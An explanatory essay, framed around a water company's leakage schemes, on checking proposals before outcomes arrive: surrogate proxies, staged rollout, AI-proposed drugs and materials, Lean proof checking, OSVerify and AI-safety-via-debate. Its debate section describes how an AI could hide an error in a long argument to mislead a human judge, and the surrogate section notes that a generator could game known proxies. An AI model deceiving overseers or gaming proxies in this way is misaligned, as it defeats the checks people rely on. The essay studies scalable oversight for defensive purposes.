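Engineers can simulate a new scheme without a record of similar ones. They adjust a computer model until it reproduces flows they have measured, then use it to calculate what the new scheme would do. A pipe model may calculate pressure and flow well but leave out how quickly old joints fail or how repair crews respond to a new schedule, and either could decide the three-year result. The engineers can look for such omissions by comparing the model's predictions with measured flows in a district they did not use to adjust it. They can also vary the inputs they are unsure of, such as the ages of the pipes. If the best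 scheme becomes the worst when the pipes are ten years older, the engineers can't use the simulation to choose a scheme until they find out how old the pipes are.

### When a proxy can stand in for the outcome

The company's proxy is a district's night flow one month after the work. Most customers are asleep at night, so much of the water still flowing is leakage. Districts with low night flow probably lose less water over three years, but that correlation alone doesn't make night flow a good test of a scheme.

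The statistician Ross Prentice set out a sufficient condition in 1989, and Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build their method on it. Once the proxy and the background facts are known, knowing whether a case received the treatment must add nothing to the prediction of the outcome:

P(outcome | proxy, background, treatment) = P(outcome | proxy, background)

Under Prentice's condition, two districts with similar pipes and the same night flow after a month should lose the same amount of water over three years on average, even if only one of them had the scheme. A scheme that lowers the pressure only at night would break the condition, because night flow would fall but the pipes would leak as much as ever during the day.

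Medicine's standard example of a misleading proxy is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. CAST tested whether this saved lives. The researchers enrolled patients in whom one of the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Every patient who received a drug had therefore already improved on the proxy, the number of extra beats.

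After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90% on the drugs and 95% on placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs and continued with a third, moricizine. They stopped that trial early too, partly because of excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment, according to a report on both trials, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

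The first two drugs increased deaths from arrhythmia, the problem they were supposed to prevent. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The drugs must have affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats did not reflect, though the researchers couldn't say how. Watching for other early signs would not have helped much, because non-fatal problems such as fainting were about equally common in both groups.

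Regulators still rely on proxies because patients can die waiting for survival data on a drug that works. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious disease on early signs such as shrinking tumours, and the maker must then run a larger trial to confirm the benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had withdrawn ten and converted 29 to regular approval, including at least nine without that evidence. Among the 26 uses without a confirmed benefit, some trials were still running and others measured only another proxy, so these uses did not all fail.

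Correcting an approval that was based on a proxy can take years. In 2020 the FDA granted Zepzelca accelerated approval for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy. It withdrew that approval on 30 September 2026, after the confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival, as Attobrah reported in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026). The FDA left in place a separate approval of Zepzelca as part of a maintenance treatment, since a proxy's failure for one use of a drug does not necessarily discredit the others.

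Proxies enter cancer medicine mainly through regular approvals, not accelerated ones. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on proxies, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

The FDA sometimes refuses to accept a proxy. In November 2026 it rejected ivonescimab for one form of lung cancer because the drug had not initially extended survival (Gardner, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*, 2026). Two weeks later, a global trial showed that ivonescimab with chemotherapy delayed the progression of lung cancer for longer than an established drug, Keytruda, with chemotherapy. Whether patients also live longer is still in question (Gardner, *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data*, 2026).

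Cancer researchers can compare proxies with outcomes across dozens of finished trials. Proxies for the success of a business strategy or the safety of an AI system need the same check, but there are far fewer past cases to use.

### Combining several short-term measures

A single measure is likely to miss some of the ways a treatment works. Athey and colleagues therefore combine several into a *surrogate index*, which is the outcome that the early measures predict. The water company could build one in three steps:

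1. Collect records of finished projects, with their early measurements, background facts such as the age of the pipes, and water losses over three years. Fit a formula that predicts the three-year loss from everything else.
2. Choose at random which of a group of districts get the new scheme, and take the same early measurements in all of them.
3. Use the formula to predict each district's three-year loss. The estimated effect is the average prediction for districts with the scheme minus the average for districts without it.

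If the formula is a weighted sum, the last step is to multiply the scheme's effect on each measure by that measure's weight and add the results. As an invented example, suppose a scheme cuts a district's night flow by 4,000 litres an hour and prevents two bursts a month. In past projects, each cut of 1,000 litres an hour in night flow was associated with a long-run saving of 15,000 litres a day, and each burst prevented per month was associated with a saving of 10,000 litres a day. The index then predicts a saving of 80,000 litres a day. Assuming instead that flow fell by the same amount at all hours would give 96,000 litres a day.

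The method makes three assumptions. Districts must have got the scheme by chance, not because of some hidden difference between them. The early measures, taken together, must satisfy Prentice's condition. And the relationship between the early measures and the outcome must be the same in the old projects as in the new experiment, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

They illustrate the danger with online advertising. If a company has learned that clicks lead to sales by studying informative advertisements, it will overrate a clickbait advertisement that attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website to the index reduces the error. AI-generated schemes carry the same risk if the generator knows which early measures the company uses.

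Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a job-training programme for people on welfare in California in the 1980s. In Riverside county, access to the programme was randomly assigned among 5,445 people, and researchers followed all of them for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tested whether a formula fitted to 13,725 people in three other places could have predicted this increase from early data.

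| Effect on employment, in percentage points | Using 1 quarter of data | Using 3 quarters | Using 6 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming the early effect lasts | 4.9 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Surrogate index | 1.1 | 4.2 | 6.1 |

After a year and a half, the index gave an estimate close to the nine-year result. Assuming the early effect would last gave almost twice the true figure, because employment gains were large at first and then faded. The index was based on how strongly early employment predicted later employment in the other places.

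The researchers could also check the assumptions because they had the nine-year results. With one quarter of data, people in the programme still had an employment rate 5.2 points higher than others with the same early record, so Prentice's condition clearly failed. With six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. Comparability, however, failed at six quarters, since people in Riverside later had an employment rate about one point lower than people elsewhere with the same record. This difference doesn't distort the estimate if it is the same for everyone, because it cancels when the control group's average is subtracted. It would distort the estimate if it were larger for people whose early results the programme had improved.

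Someone using the index to avoid a nine-year wait could not run these checks. The early data from Riverside and the full records from elsewhere cannot show whether the three assumptions hold. They also would not know that the index was still a third too low at three quarters and that they should use six. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that a new programme can use one of them.

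Most of the index's precision comes from its assumptions. When Athey and colleagues dropped Prentice's condition, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. When they dropped comparability instead, the range was from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4. The water company should therefore treat a good result on an index fitted to its engineers' old schemes only as a reason to test an AI-generated scheme further, at least until a few AI-generated schemes have run for three years.

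### What an early test is worth

An early test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. A scheme that has passed the water company's screen has a 19% chance of working. As before, a working scheme is worth £20 million, a failure loses £10 million and a full trial costs £2 million. Suppose a proxy test costs £0.3 million and passes 80% of the schemes that work and 20% of those that don't.

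The company has four ways to proceed if it doesn't drop the scheme:

- **Roll out untested:** 0.19 × 20 − 0.81 × 10 = −£4.3 million
- **Full trial first:** 0.19 × 20 − 2 = £1.8 million
- **Proxy test alone:** 0.152 × 20 − 0.162 × 10 − 0.3 = £1.1 million
- **Proxy test, then full trial if it passes:** 0.152 × 20 − 0.314 × 2 − 0.3 = £2.1 million

The chance that the scheme is good and passes the proxy test is 0.152 (0.19 × 0.8), and the chance that it is bad and passes is 0.162 (0.81 × 0.2). The chance that the company goes on to a trial is the sum of these, 0.314.

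Using both tests is best because the proxy test makes most of the trials unnecessary. On average, it saves £1.4 million in trial costs, but the company pays £0.3 million for the test and loses £0.8 million because it sometimes rejects a good scheme. A pass raises the chance that the scheme works from 19% to 48%, still well below the 80% at which rolling it out without a trial becomes better than running one.

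These results depend heavily on the false-pass rate. If the proxy test clears 40% of bad schemes instead of 20%, a scheme that passes has only a 32% chance of working. Rolling it out would lose £0.2 million on average even if the test were free, so acting on the proxy alone is worth nothing. Using the proxy before a trial would still yield £1.8 million, but so would going straight to the trial. A record of 20 failed schemes is too small to distinguish a 20% rate from a 40% one reliably, so the company would be unwise to rely on the proxy alone.

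The rates must also hold for schemes that have already passed the screen. If the screen and the proxy test make correlated errors, the bad schemes that pass the screen are also the ones most likely to pass the proxy test.

These figures leave out delay. During a three-year trial, most of the network keeps leaking, and a working scheme saves less over the rest of its life. The proxy test takes only a month. The second column below assumes that the three-year wait reduces a working scheme's value by 40%.

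| Policy | Average value, ignoring delay | Average value if the wait costs 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Roll out untested | −£4.3 million | −£4.3 million |
| Full trial | £1.8 million | £0.3 million |
| Proxy test alone | £1.1 million | £1.1 million |
| Proxy test, then full trial | £2.1 million | £0.9 million |

Using the proxy alone becomes the best of these policies once waiting reduces a working scheme's value by more than about a third, or roughly 12% a year. This holds only if the 20% false-pass rate is right. If the rate is 40%, using the proxy alone is worth nothing, however long the trial takes.

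### Pilots and staged rollout

A pilot tries the option on a small scale, so it can reveal problems that a simulation leaves out, such as crews who ignore the new schedule. But the first site is rarely typical. GAIN, a welfare-to-work programme, ran in several California counties, and Riverside was widely reported to have the largest effect on earnings. Riverside's staff encouraged people to take any job they could find, while other sites put more emphasis on training. A state that had piloted the programme only in Riverside would probably have expected too much from it elsewhere.

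The water company could make the same mistake by sending its best crew to the district that leaks most. Leakage there would probably fall somewhat even without the scheme, because a district that has just had its worst year is likely to have a better one next. The company could avoid both problems by choosing the pilot districts at random and measuring similar districts that don't get the scheme.

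In a staged rollout, the company starts with a few districts and adds more unless something goes wrong. Suppose it starts with a tenth of the network and can tell from the results whether the scheme works. If a failure at that stage loses only £1 million, starting the 19% scheme at once is worth £3.0 million on average, ignoring delay. That is more than any policy in the table, because the company loses money only if the scheme fails, whereas it pays for a trial either way. But the company may have to buy software and sign contracts before it can start. If half of the £10 million loss comes in the first stage, the same rollout loses £0.25 million on average.

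The value of a staged rollout therefore depends mostly on how much the company can undo. It can reset a pressure valve in an afternoon, but it can't undo a burst main or easily rehire repair crews it has dismissed. It should list the steps it can't undo and put them last.

Each stage must also last long enough for the harm to appear. Moricizine's excess deaths came within two weeks, while the evidence against Zepzelca took years to emerge. If the company moves to the next stage after a month because night flow looks good, it is again relying on a proxy, with all its errors.

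Accelerated drug approval is a kind of staged rollout, and it depends on someone finishing the later trial. Hilzenrath found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (2026) that many of the safety and efficacy studies the FDA lets companies run after approval are behind schedule or overdue. A company already selling a product has little to gain from a study that might lead to the product's removal from the market. The water company's managers would be in a similar position once they had announced a success. If a rule stopped the rollout on a fixed date unless the measurements had arrived, the people who wanted to continue would be responsible for getting them.

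### How AI-proposed drugs have done in trials

Drug development has the clearest sequence of physical tests. In phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people. In phase 2 they look for signs that the drug works, and in phase 3 they compare it with the alternative in hundreds or thousands of patients. FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* suggest that about 70% of drugs get past phase 1, 33% get past phase 2 and 25% to 30% get past phase 3. Together, those rates mean that about 6% or 7% of drugs that enter phase 1 pass all three phases.

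As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to the tracker. These three are among the furthest along:

| Drug | Condition | Evidence so far | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Clear or almost clear skin at 16 weeks in 69% to 71% of patients, against 11% to 13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | In 71 patients over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98.4 ml on the top dose and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo | Phase 3 results around October 2029 |
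| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | In two phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib has the strongest evidence. It also beat Sotyktu, an existing psoriasis drug, in a direct comparison, as Gardner reported in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). It is ahead partly because psoriasis is quick to test. Patients want clear skin, which shows within 16 weeks, so the trials did not need a distant proxy.

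Zasocitinib is weaker evidence about AI because its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, assessed more than 13,000 compounds with both physics-based simulation and machine learning, and because the drug acts on a target researchers already knew. Nimbus's head of research has declined to call it the first AI drug.

Rentosertib fits the label better, because generative AI proposed both the molecule and the protein it blocks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a phase 3 trial, which will follow about 320 people for a year. The encouraging earlier result came from a much smaller group over 12 weeks, and lung capacity is a proxy for how long patients live.

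AI-discovered drugs have so far done better than other drugs in phase 1, but the advantage may not last through later trials, as Bilodeau explains in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe, and a safe drug can still act on a target that has nothing to do with the disease. An AI-identified candidate from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond an early trial.

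AI systems are also designing molecules at an earlier stage. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed working binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that designing a binder from scratch has usually taken engineers months per target, while Claude worked in a session of up to 48 hours. A laboratory can test binding fairly quickly, but finding out whether a binder would make a safe and useful medicine requires the same slow trials as any other drug.

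### Predicted materials and a new enzyme system

Materials science has produced a much longer list of candidates with much less testing. Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI system called GNoME to predict 2.2 million new crystal structures (*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, 2023). They classed about 381,000 as stable, meaning that the calculated energy was low enough for the crystal not to break down into other known compounds. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, equal to about 0.2% of the stable ones. This isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the rest.

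Calculated stability is a proxy that doesn't show whether anyone can make a material or would have a use for it. Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), examined the GNoME list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Many entries were minor variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements that make practical use unlikely.

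Making a predicted material doesn't confirm the prediction either if the test used to identify the product is unreliable. In 2023 A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought that about two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements randomly occupy the same positions in the crystal. The AI system had predicted ordered versions of these compounds, and the automated analysis had failed to distinguish the ordered versions from the disordered ones.

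In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system sits beside a run of repeated DNA resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. It has passed some laboratory tests, but nobody yet knows what it does. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the search narrowed the options. Over 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, Claude searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins and recovered about 200,000 groups of the relevant enzymes. It scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to people for review.

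Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that cells copy the repeated DNA into a set of distinct short RNA molecules. In earlier data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that they have a function. But when Hunt wrote *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) in early October, the scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those molecules, and the system's function was still unknown.

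The controversy was about whether the finding was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that an expert at the University of Copenhagen said the finding matched work the Copenhagen team had been sharing with Claude. Further experiments may show what the enzyme does, but they can't show whether the search found it independently. Answering that would require records of what the agents and the people guiding them had seen.

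## Using machines to check what machines propose

The water company's expert can review five schemes a week, while software can check hundreds in an afternoon. How far the company can rely on the software depends on what the AI system produces. Software can check every step of a formal proof, and it can test a program on cases with known answers. But most leakage schemes are written as arguments in ordinary English, and checking those requires another AI system, which also makes mistakes.

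### What a proof checker can settle

Lean, the language of the Riemann hypothesis proof, checks proofs with a small core program called the kernel. "The kernel accepts it" can sound like the end of the matter, but Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three layers of verification:

| Layer | Question | Who can answer it | Cost as AI produces more claims |
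|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does every step follow? | A machine | Falls towards zero |
| Fidelity | Does the formal statement mean what someone asked? | An expert in both the subject and the formal language | About the same for each claim |
| Significance | Is the result new, and does it matter? | The research community, over time | Rises |

Only the validity of a proof can be checked mechanically. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured the files and found 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements of the results, a ratio of 379 to 1. Someone who trusts Lean's kernel to check the proofs has to read only the statements, about 0.3% of the material. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes the same point with Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a very long proof and a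 very short statement.

The short part was still hard to read. OpenAI's statements define 218 new terms, although Lean's community library already has vetted definitions of many standard notions. A reader has to compare each new definition with the usual meaning. One statement, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes about infinite groups, is 223 lines long. Only a specialist in the right branch of algebra who also reads Lean can judge it. Four weeks after the release, people were still disputing the result, and no such specialist had publicly said what the statement means. OpenAI described the release in its records as "agent-reviewed", so an AI system had done the reviewing.

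Part of that dispute may be easier to settle than Kallel and El Louadi suggest. A critic said the constructed groups lack a property the conjecture requires, but Kallel and El Louadi found that the formal statement includes this property, with its standard definition. If they are right, a valid Lean proof already shows that the groups have it, and an expert needs to examine only the other definitions.

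Small differences in a statement can matter a great deal. The Kepler conjecture concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Thomas Hales's proof limits how dense a packing can be inside a large ball, with an error that shrinks as the ball grows. The intended statement used one constant in that error for all packings, but Hales's version let the constant depend on the packing. A kernel would not flag the difference, because both are legitimate statements. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, warns that simply counting open and proved results hides such mismatches.

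The water company would make the same mistake if a program defined leakage as night flow, since cutting the pressure only at night would then look like a success.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can ever take over the fidelity check. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a machine needs the question in formal terms too, and someone then has to judge whether that translation is faithful. This shows that nobody can prove fidelity mechanically, but an AI system could still estimate it and usually be right, which is all that most human reviewers can offer.

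Machines can also find some bad statements directly. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, combines four tests, including a search for hidden assumptions and an attempt to disprove the statement. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined 54 formal statements that compiled but that reviewers had rejected as unfaithful to the original. Lean proved four of them equivalent to statements that human reviewers had accepted for the same problems. Equivalent statements can still express different claims, but the result shows which judgments the reviewers should recheck.

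Lean can also help with proofs written in English, by checking formal versions of single steps. *FaithSieve* (2026) counts the result as strong evidence only if the formal version covers the same step and makes the same claim as the English.

### The case against proofs nobody can read

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because people have read, doubted, taught and used it. They said machine verification produces long texts that nobody reads, so mathematicians can't come to trust them in this way. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions, some partial, to 372 open problems. Lean had checked 162 of the manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton call the release industrial pollution in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026).

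They object that people still have to check the definitions, that the checker is itself software with bugs, and that nobody learns anything from an unreadable proof. They have good evidence about the bugs. In the summer of 2026, Lean accepted several invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted them because it had the same weaknesses.

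The best reply comes from the forensic psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), he agrees that human judgement remains necessary but argues that people now need it before the proof, to choose the formal statement, and afterwards, to understand why the theorem is true. Anyone can rerun the proof check that comes between these two steps.

Fukui's main example, the Riemann hypothesis, answers much of the objection. The statement came from Lean's community library, where other people had written it years earlier. Two of the independent programs that accepted the proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one. The proof was completely unreadable at first, but within five days there was a version about 150 times shorter. A 265-page guide for human readers followed, though the guide leaves 13 steps of the central argument unproved.

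Fukui also submitted a proof about magic squares to a journal. A reviewer declined to look for the error and suggested writing the proof in Lean. Writing it in Lean exposed a claim the manuscript had never proved. The check was useful because it found this gap without taking up a referee's time.

The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case because experts had already vetted its short, famous statement. Most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had no Lean proof. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that about half were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three for a sign error and revised fourteen. DeMillo and Lipton are therefore largely right about specification. Their complaint that unreadable proofs are useless applies to mathematicians who want new ideas, but much less to an engineer who only needs to know that code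 meets its specification.

### Asking for a program that runs

Few practical questions have a formal proof, but a generator can often supply a program along with its answer. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured what is lost by requiring a program. It used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one version of the test, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the finished grid. In the others, it wrote a program that the researchers could run on the worked examples before submitting an answer.

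Out of 120 puzzles, the model solved 93 by answering directly and 68 with the best of the program methods. Direct answering had a larger budget, which somewhat favored it. But the gap grew to more than 30 puzzles with a newer model, so better generators haven't yet reduced the loss in accuracy from requiring a program.

The model found a program that fitted the worked examples for 106 puzzles, at least 38 more than any program method solved. Direct answering solved 28 puzzles that no other method did, and for 27 of those the researchers had a program that reproduced every worked example but failed on the new grid. Searching four times as long made no difference. A few examples can fit many rules, and running a program can't show which rule the puzzle's designer had in mind.

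Checking whether a program fits the examples produces almost no false rejections but many false passes. A program that got an example wrong hardly ever got the new grid right, so the researchers lost very little by discarding such programs.

In return for the lost accuracy, the system can use programs that fit every example to decide when to stop sampling. Stopping once two such programs gave different outputs for the new grid saved up to 38% of the budget and solved as many puzzles. Stopping at the first program that fitted saved 73% but solved ten fewer puzzles.

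People can also read a program. In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote a standard piece of error-correcting software for quantum computers in a small language of their own. This revealed a setting that the standard package doesn't offer its users. Turning it on cut the error rate of the software's first stage from 47.7% to 5.2%.

The water company should ask for a working pipe model with each scheme so that it can reject any model that fails to reproduce last year's measured flows. Passing that test is weak evidence that a model is right, because a model with old pipes and few bursts may fit the same flows as one with newer pipes and many bursts. The two could give opposite predictions about whether a scheme will work, so the company still needs to test the remaining models on flows that were not available to the AI system.

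### Separating the accusation from the verdict

For options that come only as written arguments, the obvious check is to ask a language model whether the argument is right. A model often answers badly, because it has to search a long text for anything that might be wrong and decide how much it matters, all at once. Nie and colleagues built OSVerify to separate these jobs. It works in five steps:

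1. Split the solution in two, then split each half again, unless a part is already too small to divide.
2. Ask a model to look for errors in the whole solution and in each part, with the full text always in view. The model has to name the faulty step and explain why the mistake would sink the solution.
3. Give each accusation to a validator, which decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or fatal. Repeat this 16 times and count the "fatal" verdicts.
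4. Score the solution by its worst accusation, since one fatal error is enough.
5. Reject the solution if the score reaches a threshold that keeps false rejections below a chosen limit, and send the rest to people.

False alarms from the searcher do little harm because the validator will dismiss most of them. Judging a specific accusation also seems easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level problems, the model scored a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a good one 68% of the time for whole solutions and 90% of the time for single accusations. The second figure is less certain because another AI system, GPT-6 Astra, supplied the verdicts on the accusations that were treated as correct.

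Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a single verdict from the same model and with voting, in which the model judges the whole solution 16 times. They deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate problems that are beyond the checker's own ability. These are the results for one of them, gpt-oss-120b, with false rejections held to 5%:

| Test set | Valid and invalid solutions | Invalid ones caught by voting | By OSVerify | By OSVerify with a trained validator |
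|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam (university competition) | 50 and 58 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 37 and 163 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35 and 59 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Across the tests, OSVerify sent people 46% fewer invalid solutions than voting did. Training the validator on about 1,700 examples of fatal and harmless errors raised that reduction to 57%. If the Putnam rates held for the water company's schemes, the review-cost formula would give about 13 reviews per good scheme with voting, seven with OSVerify and three with the trained version. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 left voting's results about the same.

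These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested on. In a fairer test on the Putnam problems, they set a threshold using 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify caught 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and wrongly rejected two of the 50 valid ones, while voting caught no invalid ones. But with only 50 valid solutions in the test, the actual rate at which OSVerify rejects valid solutions could plausibly be as high as about 14%.

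OSVerify has also found mistakes in real research. It was run on 11 of OpenAI's preprints and found a mistake in every one. Experts confirmed all of these mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, reports that it found an error in a number theory paper that 12 rounds of review by other leading AI systems had missed. The developers picked these cases themselves, so they don't show how often the method fails.

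The main conclusions of all 11 preprints still held after correction. Rejecting the papers because of their errors would have discarded 11 apparently good results. A confirmed error is therefore a reason to send an option back for repair, at least when the generator can repair it easily.

This kind of checking probably looks better in mathematics than it would elsewhere. Everything that decides whether a proof is right is on the page, one bad step can ruin it, and experts usually agree when someone points to that step. The water company's schemes may save plenty of water despite an arithmetic mistake, or fail without one because the map is wrong or the repair crews ignore the new schedule. The company could use such a checker to find contradictions, bad sums and ignored constraints, but it would have to write its own definition of a fatal error. It also shouldn't treat a lack of reported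 errors as evidence that a scheme will work.

### Letting a person judge a debate

In OSVerify, machines flag possible errors and make the first judgment on whether they are real. Researchers on scalable oversight have proposed similar arrangements in which a person judges, even when the question as a whole is too hard for that person to answer.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggest having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. One system might claim that a leakage scheme will save 5 million litres a day. The other replies that the figure for one district is too high, then that this figure assumes new pipes, and finally that a particular main dates from 1911. The judge only has to look up the age of that main.

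A result from complexity theory supports using debate to check answers. A judge with limited time who reads one written argument can settle the questions in NP, the class whose answers are quick to check. If two perfect debaters argue in front of the same judge, the judge can settle the questions in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger. It includes questions such as who wins certain board games with perfect play. The debate follows one line of the game, with each side choosing its best moves, so the judge doesn't have to examine every line. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the final point right.

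In decomposition, people split a hard question into smaller ones, answer those with or without AI help, and combine the answers. Nobody has to understand the whole question, but someone has to trust the way the answers are combined. If a conclusion depends on 100 answers, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong.

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) describes a version with levels. People first train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone. They then use it to judge harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and repeat. Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, admitted that nobody knew how to tell which level a task belongs to. This matters because people at the higher levels rely on assistants whose work they can't check directly.

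Debate has a weakness that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose one AI system defends its figure of 5 million litres with a 100-step calculation, and one step contains a mistake that is very hard to find. The other system is confident that the total is wrong but can't locate the mistake. If it challenges a step at random, 99 times out of 100 the judge will see a correct step. The judge would also see a correct step if the whole calculation were sound, so the debate provides almost no evidence about whether the total is right.

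Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have published two replies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent with far more computing power. These rules work if the task breaks into steps the honest side can carry out itself, so they don't cover every obfuscated argument.

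Their *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tackles the problem more directly. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, only has to assign each a probability of being true. The prover then has to show that one of these estimates is too high or too low. In the leakage example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps 99%, which makes the whole calculation 37% likely to be right if errors are independent. If the prover can't locate the mistake either, it can't improve on those estimates, so the estimator doesn't need to find the bad step.

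The proof requires arguments that are not too sensitive to small errors in the estimates. The 100-step calculation is far too sensitive, since changing each estimate from 99% to 99.9% raises the total from 37% to 90%. An honest prover would need a less sensitive argument for its conclusion, but for many true claims nobody knows whether one exists.

Early experiments with human judges were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported one in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). Longer debates had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

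*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with the debaters' help, compared with 60% without help. In all of these experiments the debaters knew something that the judge didn't, which is easier to overcome than a gap in ability. A debater can settle a point by quoting the story, but no quotation will settle whether a 100-step calculation is sound.

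In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with strong mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. These judges were 4% to 10% more accurate after hearing two AI systems argue than after consulting one. Judges with mainstream views gained up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims, while sceptical judges, who most needed the help, gained 4.7%.

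Together, these experiments support hearing two opposed advisers rather than one. The water company could already do this by asking a second AI system for the most damaging specific objection to each leading scheme and having the expert rule on that objection first. The experiments don't test what happens when the AI systems are much better engineers than the expert.

### Checking the reasoning instead of the result

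The company can examine the reasoning behind a scheme now, three years before it sees the outcome. Process supervision means training or selecting an AI system by the quality of its individual reasoning steps.

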